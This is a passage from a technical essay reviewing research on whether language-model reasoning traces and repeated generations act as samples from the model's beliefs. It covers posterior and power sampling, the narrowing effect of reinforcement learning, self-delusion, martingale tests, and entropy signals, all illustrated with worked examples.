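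$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\hat q_S(y_i|y_j)] - p(y_i|y_j)\big|^2 < \big|\hat q_D(y_i|y_j) - p(y_i|y_j)\big|^2.$$

In the proof, both terms of $R$ apply to neighbours, so the $q$ that minimizes it mixes the true conditional probability with a uniform guess. The data provide no information about how distant variables are related, so only the uniform term applies and direct prediction gives every value the probability $1/|\mathcal{X}|$. Chaining the neighbour links gives an estimate that averages $\lambda\, p(y_i|y_j) + (1-\lambda)/|\mathcal{X}|$, where $\lambda$ is the product of the links' weights on the true conditional probabilities. Its squared bias is $(1-\lambda)^2$ times that of the direct guess. With a weight of 0.8 per link, the squared bias is 13% of the direct guess's after two links and 80% after ten.

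The proof also assumes that for each value of the target, the conditional probabilities sum to 1 over the values of the observed variable. The A, B, C chain breaks this assumption, because 0.8 and 0.1 sum to 0.9, but reasoning still helps there. If each learned link is a weighted average of the true probability (80%) and an even guess of 0.5 (20%), the chained estimate averages 0.64, which is closer to the true value of 0.73 than the direct estimate of 0.5.

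The theorem is about bias, the error that remains after averaging over infinitely many chains. The average of only a few chains is noisy, so it can be less accurate than a direct guess. Suppose the direct guess in the example were 0.60, for a squared error of 0.017. The expected squared error from averaging $n$ chains is $0.044/n$, which is larger than 0.017 for one or two chains and smaller for three. Prystawski and colleagues similarly found that, in trained networks, one or two chains gave a larger error than direct prediction and more than three gave a smaller one.

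### The experiment

For the main experiment, they generated random networks of 100 two-valued variables with 100 links and kept the ten with the strongest dependencies between distant variables. They trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples from each network. Each sample listed values such as "X42=1" for one neighbourhood of the network, with about a fifth of its variables missing. In every network, 25 pairs of related but non-adjacent variables never appeared together in a sample. The test was to estimate one variable in such a pair from the other, and the estimators that reason used ten chains.

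With local training data, free generation was significantly more accurate than direct prediction and about as accurate as scaffolded generation. In 70% of cases, the variables the model wrote fully screened off one member of the pair from the other. Writing irrelevant variables didn't help. When each training sample showed nearly all the variables, direct prediction did about as well as reasoning. When the neighbourhoods came from the wrong network, the models never reliably learned the local links that reasoning depends on. Direct prediction was almost perfect for pairs that had appeared together in local training data.

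Combining local data with reasoning also required less training data. Free generation converged after about 200 million tokens of local data. Direct prediction took about 650 million tokens to become as accurate, even in a model trained on all the variables at once, including the test pairs.

So text can contain sampled values of latent variables, and averaging over the chains can sum those variables out. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The training text consisted entirely of samples from the true distribution, so the models learned good probabilities for each step. Web text about a legal dispute isn't sampled from such a well-defined distribution. The researchers' code also did the averaging, outside the network.

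### Draws that come too early

Left-to-right generation can't revise an early draw to fit a later constraint. Suppose the model has written B = 1, and a search tool then returns C = 0. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B = 1 drops from 0.9 to $0.18/0.27 = 0.67$. But 90% of chains already contain B = 1, and those tokens stay in the prefix even if the model later writes a correction.

*Forward sampling* draws causes before their effects are known, while *posterior sampling* draws them given the effects. If C = 0 were in the prompt from the start, a perfect next-token predictor would write B = 1 with probability 0.67, so its forward samples would also be posterior samples. Real models struggle to do this when the constraint is complicated. A typical case is writing the fourth sentence of a story whose fifth sentence is fixed.

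Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, treat chain-of-thought reasoning as a problem of this kind. If $X$ is the question, $Z$ the reasoning and $Y$ the answer, the posterior over reasoning is

$$p(Z|X,Y) = \frac{p(XZY)}{\sum_{Z'} p(XZ'Y)}.$$

Scoring one candidate $Z$ takes a single pass over the text. Sampling $Z$ one token at a time is much harder, because the right probability for each token depends on a sum over every possible continuation.

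Hu and colleagues train a model to do the sampling. They use a *generative flow network*, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model learns to produce each text with a probability proportional to its reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the model towards the texts with the highest reward. They set the reward to $p(XZY)$, so a fully trained model would draw its reasoning from the posterior, left to right, with the usual amount of computation per token.

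The first test of the method was generating random integers between 0 and 100. The original model's numbers were far from uniform, with a divergence of 3.37, and training with the method reduced this to 0.0001. PPO, a standard algorithm that maximizes reward, taught the model to produce valid integers but left the distribution heavily skewed, because all valid integers earned the same reward.

In a harder test, a 6-billion-parameter model learned to add and subtract three or four numbers with a limited calculator. On problems with five numbers, it got 41% right after training with posterior sampling, compared with 13% after supervised training and 6% after PPO. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were subjective, posterior sampling was ahead with 10 or 20 labelled examples but slightly behind supervised training with 50.

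### Monte Carlo over reasoning text

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, sample from the same posterior differently. They want to raise the probability of the correct answer averaged over all possible reasoning, and the gradient of that quantity is an average over the posterior. Their algorithm stores one piece of reasoning per training question. At each step the model writes a new one, which replaces the old one if it leads to the correct answer. The model then trains on the stored reasoning. This is *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, in which each sample depends on the one before. The rule for replacing reasoning follows from the standard acceptance formula when reasoning either leads to the correct answer or doesn't.

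In this setup, every text in the posterior ends in the correct answer by definition. The samples differ in the reasoning that leads to that answer, so their spread represents uncertainty about the reasoning and none about the answer.

Karan and Du apply Markov chain Monte Carlo at the time of use, with no training and no knowledge of the answer. Their target is the whole-text sharpening described earlier, with the probability of each text $\mathbf{x}$ raised to the power $\alpha = 4$. Their algorithm extends the text by 192 tokens and then makes ten attempts to improve it. In each attempt it picks a random position, writes a new version $\mathbf{x}'$ of everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability

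$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(\mathbf{x}')^{\alpha}\, r(\mathbf{x}|\mathbf{x}')}{p(\mathbf{x})^{\alpha}\, r(\mathbf{x}'|\mathbf{x})}\right\},$$

where $r$ is the probability of proposing one version from the other. Then it adds the next 192 tokens. Because the random position can be anywhere in the text so far, the algorithm can revise early draws that fit badly with what came later.

The sampler raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% that the same model reached after reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature alone raised accuracy to 69.0%, most of the gain. On programming problems, another small model scored 73% with the sampler and 13% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The sampler needed about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

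Sharpened samples are a poor guide to the model's uncertainty. In the A, B, C example, raising each text's probability to the fourth power increases $P(C{=}1)$ from 0.73 to 0.996. Karan and Du's algorithm also returns only the final state of its Markov chain, which discards the spread of the texts it visited.

Sharpening can even change which answer is most probable. Suppose three different derivations, each with probability 0.2, lead to the right answer, and a fourth, with probability 0.4, leads to a wrong one. The right answer has 60% of the probability before sharpening and 16% after. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found that sharpening lowered the accuracy of majority voting in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

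Arzhantsev and colleagues avoid this by summing over the derivations first and sharpening the answers afterwards, which would raise the probability of the right answer from 60% to 84%. Their approximation samples up to 32 traces and writes one answer that the traces jointly support. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it scored about 90%, compared with 81% for ordinary sampling and 76% for Karan and Du's method.

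Other successors from 2026 mostly try to sample the sharpened distribution more efficiently. *Sample Where You Struggle* concentrates the resampling on uncertain positions. *Power-SMC* generates many partial texts in parallel, periodically copying those with high weights and dropping those with low ones. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* reports that methods of this type scale better than Markov chains, although generating several answers and picking the best remains a strong competitor. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* runs several Markov chains that exchange states. They beat a single longer chain with the same token budget in all eight comparisons, which suggests that single chains get stuck.

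The gains can disappear on hard problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Karan and Du's sampler on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-4B-Base. The sampler solved 9.6% of the problems, ordinary sampling 10.0%, and greedy decoding 16.7%. Across the paper's AIME runs, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that accurate sharpening helps only if the model is already reasonably good at the task.

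### What reinforcement learning does to the draws

Most current reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning in which a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the answer is uncertain, this reward discourages faithful sampling. Suppose C is 1 in 73% of cases where A is 1. A model that samples its answers in those proportions is right $0.73^2 + 0.27^2 = 61\%$ of the time, while one that always answers C = 1 is right 73% of the time. The reward doesn't depend on B, so the model can write any value for B as long as it then answers C = 1.

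Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, found this narrowing in medical diagnosis. They sampled three answers per case from a model trained in the usual way, and the answers had a diversity score of 0.62, where 1 means that all three differ. They then trained a model to list three different diagnoses in one response. This model covered more of the plausible diseases, but its top answer was correct 42% of the time instead of 50%.

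Mathematics problems have one correct answer, so in principle a model can vary its reasoning and still earn the full reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the reward alone doesn't encourage this variation, because a model that always repeats one correct solution earns as much as one that uses many.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|a)$, for how far the trained model $q$ moves from the *base model* $a$, the model before reinforcement learning. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best possible $q$ approaches the base model conditioned on the answer being correct. Phan and colleagues sample from this same posterior over reasoning, so in this limit, sampling from the best possible $q$ is posterior sampling.

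Dymetman argues that real training misses the ideal distribution because a network can't represent it exactly. The network has to trade accuracy against variety, and a small $\beta$ favors accuracy. In a toy example with five possible outputs, one distribution is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Another is correct 93% of the time and keeps nearly all the variety, but training favors the first. *SAGE* (2026) notes that some training recipes drop the penalty.

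Reinforcement learning therefore gives little reason to expect a model's samples to match any posterior, though it seems to change surprisingly few tokens. Zhang and colleagues let a base model write the text but used the reinforcement-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, the base model solved 10.0% per attempt, the trained model 19.3% and the hybrid 18.4%. With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% at least once and the trained model only 61.4%, so most of the gain in per-attempt accuracy didn't require the loss of variety.

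The other 96% of the tokens were random draws from the base model, but they depended on the borrowed tokens before them, and the hybrid's responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Earlier studies that Zhang and colleagues cite found that reinforcement learning mostly changes high-entropy tokens. If so, the 4% may include many of the most uncertain draws.

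## Does a model read its own tokens as samples?

Suppose a model writes "B = 1" after a draw that could easily have gone the other way. The next forward pass receives those tokens in the same form as the user's question or a search result. If the chain of thought is a sampling code that the model reads, later steps have to treat "B = 1" as one of several possible draws. If they treat it as an established fact, the model becomes more confident without any new evidence.

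### Mistaking a choice for evidence

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion. They illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert's choices correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize. But the records leave out what the expert knew, so when the model has to choose, it picks each box with probability 0.5. It then predicts with certainty that the box it picked holds the prize.

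With fallible experts the error builds up more slowly. Suppose the prize is equally likely to be in either box and experts name the right one 90% of the time. A model that writes "box 1", and then conditions on those words as if an expert had written them, gets

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{"box 1"}) = \frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.5} = 0.9.$$

The correct probability is still 0.5, because the model's random pick carries no information about the prize. If the model then writes a second expert's independent opinion, the two opinions agree with probability 0.82. If they do, the model's probability rises to 0.988, even though it started at 0.5 and neither opinion gave it any evidence.

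Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's own choices as interventions. In causal inference, $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks a value that somebody set, as opposed to one that somebody observed. Let $\theta$ be the location of the prize, $a$ the choice and $o$ the outcome. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a), \qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

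The second formula drops $P(a\mid\theta)$, the evidence that an expert's choice would have provided, but the model can still learn from what it finds in the box.

Another simulation used five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The simulated expert played the best machine 60% of the time. An imitator that conditioned on its own choices settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of those runs, it played the same bad machine 19 times out of 20 and won five times. An imitator that treated its choices as interventions found the best machine in all three runs.

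The objection doesn't apply to every sampled token. In the A, B, C example, a rollout can write B = 1 and then predict C as if B were certainly 1 without causing an error, because the average over rollouts is still the correct 0.73. Averaging doesn't correct the error in the box example, because every rollout gives its chosen box a 0.9 probability of holding the prize when the real chance is 0.5. The sampled values of B are hypotheses, which the rollouts try in proportion to their probability, whereas opening a box is an action, from which the model wrongly infers that whoever opened it knew something about where the prize was. In both examples, though, a single rollout expresses more confidence than is justified.

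Factual questions can produce the same error. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The next forward pass receives text that names Maxwell as the author. People who write such sentences have usually checked, so the model continues as though Maxwell were the author.

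How much this matters depends on the prompt and the training. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the rest of the context already settles the hidden facts. Douglas and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results removes the delusion, and they show improvement in small models that play simple games. The training data must include the results. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding model-written text to a training corpus only confirms the model's errors, since a corpus of confident guesses about Maxwell contains no record that the guesses were wrong.

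### A test for drift

A *martingale* is a random sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. A coherent Bayesian's predictions have this property, because someone who expects new data to raise their estimate on average should have raised it already.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this into a test for language models. Given observations $z_1,\dots,z_n$ whose order doesn't matter, the model's predictions should satisfy

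$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})$$

for every $k$. To check this, one lets the model generate many continuations of the data and sees whether its average prediction changes along the way. If it does, the model has altered its own predictions by querying itself, which Falck and colleagues call introspective hallucination.

The deluded model from the box example passes the test. Before it writes any opinions, the probability that the next one will be "box 1" is 0.5. After the first opinion, the probability is either 0.82 or 0.18, which average to 0.5. A model that ignored its own text and always predicted 0.5 would also pass. Passing therefore doesn't show that a model reads its tokens as samples, but failing does show that its sampled tokens shift its predictions in a predictable direction.

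Passing is still useful to someone who can look at many long continuations. In the box example, the share of "box 1" opinions settles near 90% in about half of them and near 10% in the rest. This split represents the uncertainty about where the prize is. Statisticians call the distribution of these long-run values the *martingale posterior*. Someone who reads only one continuation sees just the experts' 10% error rate.

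Falck and colleagues tested models that are now well out of date. They showed each one 50 random zeros and ones and had it continue the sequence. Most models passed when they generated 25 more values, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but failures were more frequent when they generated 100 more. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the data came from a bell curve. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a text version about symptoms and disease in a series of patients.

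A later test comes closer to ordinary use. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context, and computed the exact probability of each option at every step. The average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then levelled off. The drift was much smaller when the researchers began the context with five answers they had drawn independently using the ordinary prompt.

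Kim and colleagues suggest that a list of past answers gives the model a summary of its own uncertainty, because the list is uniform when the model is sure and mixed when it isn't. That would be a case of a model reading its own tokens as samples. But the prompt had to request repeated answers, and it included a random-looking string of letters as an example, which may have caused some of the early drift. Accuracy on a set of common-sense questions was 50% without the independent answers and 78% with five of them, the same as with the ordinary prompt. Matching the ordinary prompt's average accuracy is also necessary but not sufficient for passing the full test.

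*Position* (2025) reports that the early drift seen in chat models also occurs in small networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction, which satisfy the property after the first few steps. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) acknowledges that current models fail the exact test but argues that the test is too strict. A model can violate the identity and still predict a whole sequence nearly as well as a Bayesian would, as measured by its total surprise at the data.

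### Drift along a chain of thought

Reasoning text is harder to test because it rarely states a probability at each step. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a second model, GPT-4o, read each trace and score how strongly it favoured a claim at successive points. They then fitted

$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon,$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the earlier score, $\Delta b$ is the change and $\epsilon$ is an error term. For a coherent reasoner, $\beta_1$ is zero. A value of 0.1 means that a trace that favours a claim at 80% moves up by five percentage points more per step than a trace that favours it at 30%.

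The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.04 for forecasting questions, 0.09 for judging scientific papers and 0.10 for debates about values. Prompts that encouraged critical thinking hardly reduced the slope. So reasoning tended to strengthen whatever view the trace started with, as one would expect if models treated their own earlier statements as evidence for that view.

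Random scoring errors can't explain the result, because they would push the slope below zero (a score that starts too high by accident tends to fall afterwards). But a systematic error might. If models hedge more at the start of a trace than at the end, the judge would score the early text too close to 50%, and the model would seem to grow more confident even if it hadn't. GPT-4o's scores correlated with those of two human raters, at 0.88 and 0.72, but the humans read the same text, so hedging could have misled them too.

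*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) avoids the judge by using the probability that the model assigns to its chosen option. Writing out the reasoning raised this probability even when the choice was wrong. The paper suggests that this may happen because the model conditions on its own tokens, but leaves the question open.

### A signal for how unlikely a token was

To read a token as a sample, a model needs some information at later steps about the distribution the token came from. The token's *surprise*, $S=-\ln p$, would provide some of this information. It is 0.69 nats for a token with a probability of 50% and 0.01 nats for one with a probability of 99%. G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that models carry this information forward and use it.

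In one experiment, researchers grouped activations in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by the surprise of the latest token and averaged each group. They then steered the model by pushing its activations towards one of these averages during a forward pass. Pushing towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next-token distribution, and pushing towards low surprise lowered it. The output entropy could also be read from the activations, but steering that signal across a range of 0.93 nats changed the output entropy in chat by only 0.04 nats. By the standard of Haefner and colleagues, the model uses the surprise signal, but nothing that determines the output entropy seems to use the entropy signal.

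In another experiment they kept the context fixed, appended tokens of varying probability and measured how the entropy changed from $H$ to $H'$. The results roughly followed a straight line,

$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\cdot\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta.$$

The fraction on the right is the excess surprise, or how much more surprising the token was than the model's distribution implied. The slope $a$ was similar for chat prompts, the same model reading web text, and the base model reading web text. The intercept $\beta$ was near zero for web text but strongly negative for chat.

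At temperature 1, the expected surprise of a sampled token equals the entropy of the distribution it came from, so the first term averages to zero and the average relative change is $\beta$. Suppose, for example, that $a=0.2$, $\beta=-0.4$ and $H=1$ nat. A token exactly as surprising as expected then lowers the entropy to 0.6 nats, while an unusually unlikely token, with three times the expected surprise, leaves it at 1 nat. So a typical first token of a chat reply makes the model more certain about what comes next.

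Entropy can fall without any delusion, because the next token is a different quantity at every position and a sentence can become easier to predict once it is under way. The signal is also limited as a way of reading draws. The slope is about the same for web text, so an unlikely word has much the same effect whether a stranger wrote it or the model's own sampler picked it. Ortega and colleagues' remedy requires the model to distinguish these cases, treating $x$ and $\mathrm{do}(x)$ as entirely different symbols.

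Post-trained models seem to distinguish their own text from another model's. G. and Lindsey had one model read conversations in the same format, some with its own replies and some with another model's. The directions that encoded surprise and entropy in one case were nearly at right angles to those in the other. But the model doesn't seem to discount its own choices as evidence. Doing so would keep it less certain after them, and its entropy was lower on its own text.

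### How certain models are on their own text

The median next-token entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text. Entropy is 0.02 nats when one token has a probability of about 99.7% and a single alternative has the rest. An entropy of 1.74 nats is equivalent to choosing among nearly six equally likely tokens.

Much of that gap comes from comparing a chatbot's answers with miscellaneous web pages, and from the chat format, which the web text lacked. In a fairer comparison, G. and Lindsey had several models read answers to the same 20 questions, all formatted as the assistant's turn. Each of five models had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, so the effect isn't just due to one model writing predictable prose. The difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models of about 70 billion parameters, and close to zero for models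 of about 2 billion parameters and for base models.

The effect appears during post-training. In OLMo-3 32B, an open model with published intermediate versions, it first appeared after training on example answers, and only when the text was in the assistant's turn. Training on preferred and rejected answers extended it to other formats, and reinforcement learning widened it further.

Decoding settings can add to a model's certainty. When G. and Lindsey sampled from the base model at temperature 1, its entropy stayed roughly flat over the length of a text. At lower temperatures it fell steadily as unsurprising tokens accumulated in the prefix, and at a high temperature it rose. A low temperature therefore narrows both the distribution each token is drawn from and the model's later distributions.

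### Choosing the topic before the first token

Some of what looks like an open choice is nearly settled before the reply begins. G. and Lindsey gave models eight open prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 replies to each at temperature 1. For every prompt, the post-trained model's replies covered fewer topics than the base model's, and a larger share went to the most common one. (*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds a similar collapse across repeated calls on survey questions.)

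They also started some replies with a few words, such as "Haggis is", taken from the model's own answer to a more specific request. In the post-trained model, the rest of the reply had higher entropy when these words followed the open request for a food than when they followed a request to describe haggis. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the words narrowed down an open question. The post-trained result makes sense if the model had already settled on another food.

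A further experiment located the plan at the positions of the user's prompt. The researchers asked the model to answer and then judge whether someone else had written the start of its answer. They then replaced the prompt's cached keys and values with those from the corresponding specific prompt, so that the stored plan matched the inserted words. In five subject areas, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" had been between 0.56 and 0.99. After the swap, it was below 0.01 in four of them and 0.16 in the fifth. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so later steps can compare the text with the plan stored at the prompt. This comparison doesn't use the surprise signal, since the part of the swap in the entropy and surprise directions had no effect on the verdict.

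If the replies discuss different foods, the model can't have fully committed to one before the first token, because the forward pass over the prompt is the same in all 50 runs. The prompt fixes a narrow distribution over topics, and sampling selects from it. If one food has a probability of 90% and another 10%, the choice has an entropy of 0.33 nats, compared with 2.3 nats for ten equally likely foods.

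So chat models do detect how unlikely a sampled token was, and they respond sensibly by spreading probability over more options after an unlikely one. But most of their sampled tokens were nearly certain to be chosen, and such tokens can convey almost no uncertainty about anything else. G. and Lindsey used simple questions and mostly one model, so the results may differ for long reasoning traces.

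Reasoning traces do contain high-entropy tokens, though many of them concern phrasing. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, split the next-token distribution into connectives and formatting on one side and everything else, which they call content, on the other. If $s$ is the total probability of connectives and formatting, then

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^{\mathcal S} + (1-s)\,H^{\mathcal C},$$

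where $H_b(s)$ is the entropy of the choice between the two groups, and $H^{\mathcal S}$ and $H^{\mathcal C}$ are the entropies within them. Suppose the model is equally likely to write a connective or some content, has five equally likely connectives, and has almost decided on the content ($H^{\mathcal C}=0.08$). The total is 1.54 nats. At a position where connectives have a probability of only 2% and the content is wide open ($H^{\mathcal C}=1.34$), the total is just 1.41 nats.

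In models trained on mathematics or on another model's reasoning, connectives and formatting made up 26% to 41% of the most uncertain fifth of token positions. But the choice between connectives such as "wait" and "thus" can change what the model writes next. In one reasoning model, Papamichalis and Ruane measured 0.81 nats of mutual information between a connective and the first content token after it. Token entropy in a trace is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty about the answer.

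### Several candidates in one trace

A trace can also express uncertainty explicitly by naming several possible answers. The model could then base its final stated confidence on the trace. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 270 questions. They measured how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones using the *ROC-AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an ROC-AUC of 0.5.

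The score rose from 0.56 without reasoning to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. Some of the gain could come from better answers, because accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%. But on questions of fact, the score rose from 0.66 to 0.84 with about 220 tokens of reasoning, while accuracy barely changed (51% to 53%). Ten short independent answers, which used about the same number of tokens, did slightly better at 0.89.

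Podolak and Verma then had a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, predict the final answer from the reasoning text, and used the entropy of its prediction as a measure of uncertainty. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this measure scored 0.841 and DeepSeek's stated confidence scored 0.851. They conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden confidence to report and has to explore the alternatives in writing before it can state its confidence.

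The results support a weaker conclusion, that this model doesn't *report* its confidence well until it has written something. Its activations might hold information that doesn't appear in a short answer. The rank correlation between the outside reader's scores and DeepSeek's was only 0.57, so the two often disagreed about which questions were uncertain, even though they were about equally good at spotting errors. The outside reader was also helped by a list of candidates that always included the correct answer, even if the trace had never mentioned it.

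It is also doubtful that the alternatives were samples. Podolak and Verma generated the reasoning at temperature 0.1, where a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1 produces the less likely one about once in 4,800 draws. The improvement in confidence therefore came from text with very little randomness, in which the model was closer to listing possibilities than to sampling them.

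The published example trace shows how a list of candidates differs from a sample. When asked where the Fitzwilliam Museum is, the model mentions London, Cambridge, Oxford, Manchester and Birmingham, and ends with Cambridge at 95% confidence. Giving each city equal weight would put Cambridge at 20%. The model brings up Oxford only to reject it, and it repeatedly describes its confidence in words, as the prompt instructed. An outside reader can recover a good estimate from such descriptions without counting candidates.

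The candidate answers in a reasoning trace are not guaranteed to appear in proportion to their probability. Even if the first is a fair draw, the rest may largely repeat it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) extracted the candidate answers from 3,427 mathematics traces for each of eight reasoning models. In over 90% of cases, a candidate matched the previous one. Changes from a wrong answer to a right one usually made up less than 2% of cases. The text after the first candidate made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and improved accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

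Some of this agreement would occur even if the candidates were independent draws. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time, two separate rollouts agree about 90% of the time. But the pattern also held on AIME problems, where models typically solve 30% to 80%, so easy questions probably don't explain all of the agreement. A direct test would compare how often candidates agree within a trace with how often the first candidates of independent rollouts agree on the same question.

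Copying makes a big difference when a question is truly uncertain. Suppose independent rollouts would answer X 70% of the time and Y 30%, so that two of them agree 58% of the time. Suppose also that each new candidate in a trace either copies the last one, with probability $c$, or is a fresh draw. For successive candidates to agree 90% of the time, $c$ has to be 0.76. The number of independent draws that would estimate the probability of X as precisely as $n$ such candidates is

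$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)c^k}.$$

Ten candidates then give about as much information as two independent draws. The 100 traces that Kang and colleagues had people check had about four candidates each, which would give about as much information as 1.4 independent draws.

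## Do repeated generations sample what a model believes?

Separate rollouts can't affect each other's answers, so a hundred of them are a hundred independent draws. If 70 name Canberra as Australia's capital and 30 name Sydney, the 70% measures the model's tendency to produce that answer, not its degree of belief in it. Philosophers have usually defined degrees of belief through behaviour, such as the odds at which a person would bet.

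### Belief as a tendency to produce samples

Icard's *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* defends the idea for people. On this view, people have internal models that can generate instances of a subject. Someone's probability for an event is roughly how often their model would generate it, so the mind doesn't have to store the number.

Icard's example is a small network that generates imaginary rooms, with five units for a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink, and one weight for each pair. The units switch on and off at random, with odds that depend on the weights and on which other units are on. The network produces a chair 81% of the time when the window and lamp are held on, and 24% of the time when the stove and sink are held on. These ten weights determine 80 such conditional probabilities, which answers the old complaint that a mind couldn't store enough of them. A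 prompt similarly fixes part of a situation, and the language model's rollouts fill in the rest.

According to Icard, anything that plays the role of subjective probability should capture how likely things look to the agent, respond to evidence, and combine with preferences to guide action.

The evidence comes partly from *probability matching*. When one event happens 70% of the time and another 30%, people often predict them in about those proportions, although they would be right more often if they always predicted the more common one. Icard explains this by supposing that people draw a few samples and give the most frequent answer, breaking ties at random. With one or two samples, this rule gives the more common answer 70% of the time (for two, $0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70$). With three, it does so 78% of the time. Across many experiments, people behaved as though they drew more samples when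 more was at stake.

A group could also match probabilities if each member always gave the same answer and the members disagreed, so repeated guesses by one person are better evidence of sampling. In an experiment that Icard cites, Vul and Pashler asked people to estimate the same quantities twice and found that the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging helped more when the guesses were three weeks apart and people were less likely to remember their first one.

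Icard also considers cases where what comes to mind seems a poor guide to belief. A hiker who meets a snake may immediately imagine a deadly bite, even where venomous snakes are rare. Icard replies that the inflated frequency of this thought may be the probability the hiker is acting on, since it causes the fright. That reply doesn't cover a hiker who keeps imagining the snake reciting Shakespeare, because that thought doesn't affect what the hiker does. Icard leaves open how to tell such idle imaginings from genuine samples.

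Guesses about rolls of a die with five red sides and one green side are even harder to explain by sampling. Nearly everyone guesses red every time, but someone who guessed from a single sample would guess green one time in six, and someone who took the majority of three samples would guess green 7% of the time. Icard accepts that people don't sample here. He expects them to sample when a problem is difficult, but not too difficult, and a rich intuitive model can solve it unconsciously, though he admits that this is vague.

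### What rollouts would have to do

Icard's account doesn't fit a language model when its answers are very short. He prefers sampling to the rival *softmax* rule, which picks options with probabilities computed from their values. One of his reasons is that a brain following the softmax rule literally would have to compute the probabilities first. A language model does compute them first for its next token. If the answer is one token, the forward pass already outputs the 0.7, and the draw adds nothing to the representation. The sampling view is more useful when the model reasons before answering, because then there may be no forward pass that outputs the answer's probability.

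The requirement about action is the hardest for rollouts to meet. If an agent concludes in one rollout that a file is safe to delete and deletes it, its doubt exists only in that it would have kept the file in other rollouts. The agent is following Icard's rule with one sample, and it has the same problem as the animal that eats a doubtful berry 70% of the time. Pooling the rollouts requires an outside program.

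Icard describes a choice that could reveal whether an agent decides by sampling. Two states are equally likely. One bet pays 0.9 in either state, another pays 2 in the first state only, and a third pays 2 in the second state only. An agent that adds up each bet's payoffs over its samples and picks the highest total never takes the safe bet, because one of the others always averages at least 1. An agent that chooses by softmax over log expected payoff takes the safe bet about 31% of the time. The same test would work on a language model that has to name a state before it bets.

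### Models that can't draw on request

The main evidence against treating rollouts as beliefs is that many models can't follow a distribution even when the prompt spells it out. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, called GPT-4o 200 times per condition at temperature 1 and asked for one answer per call. They compared the answer frequencies $p$ with the target $q$ using the *total variation distance*,

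$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|,$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

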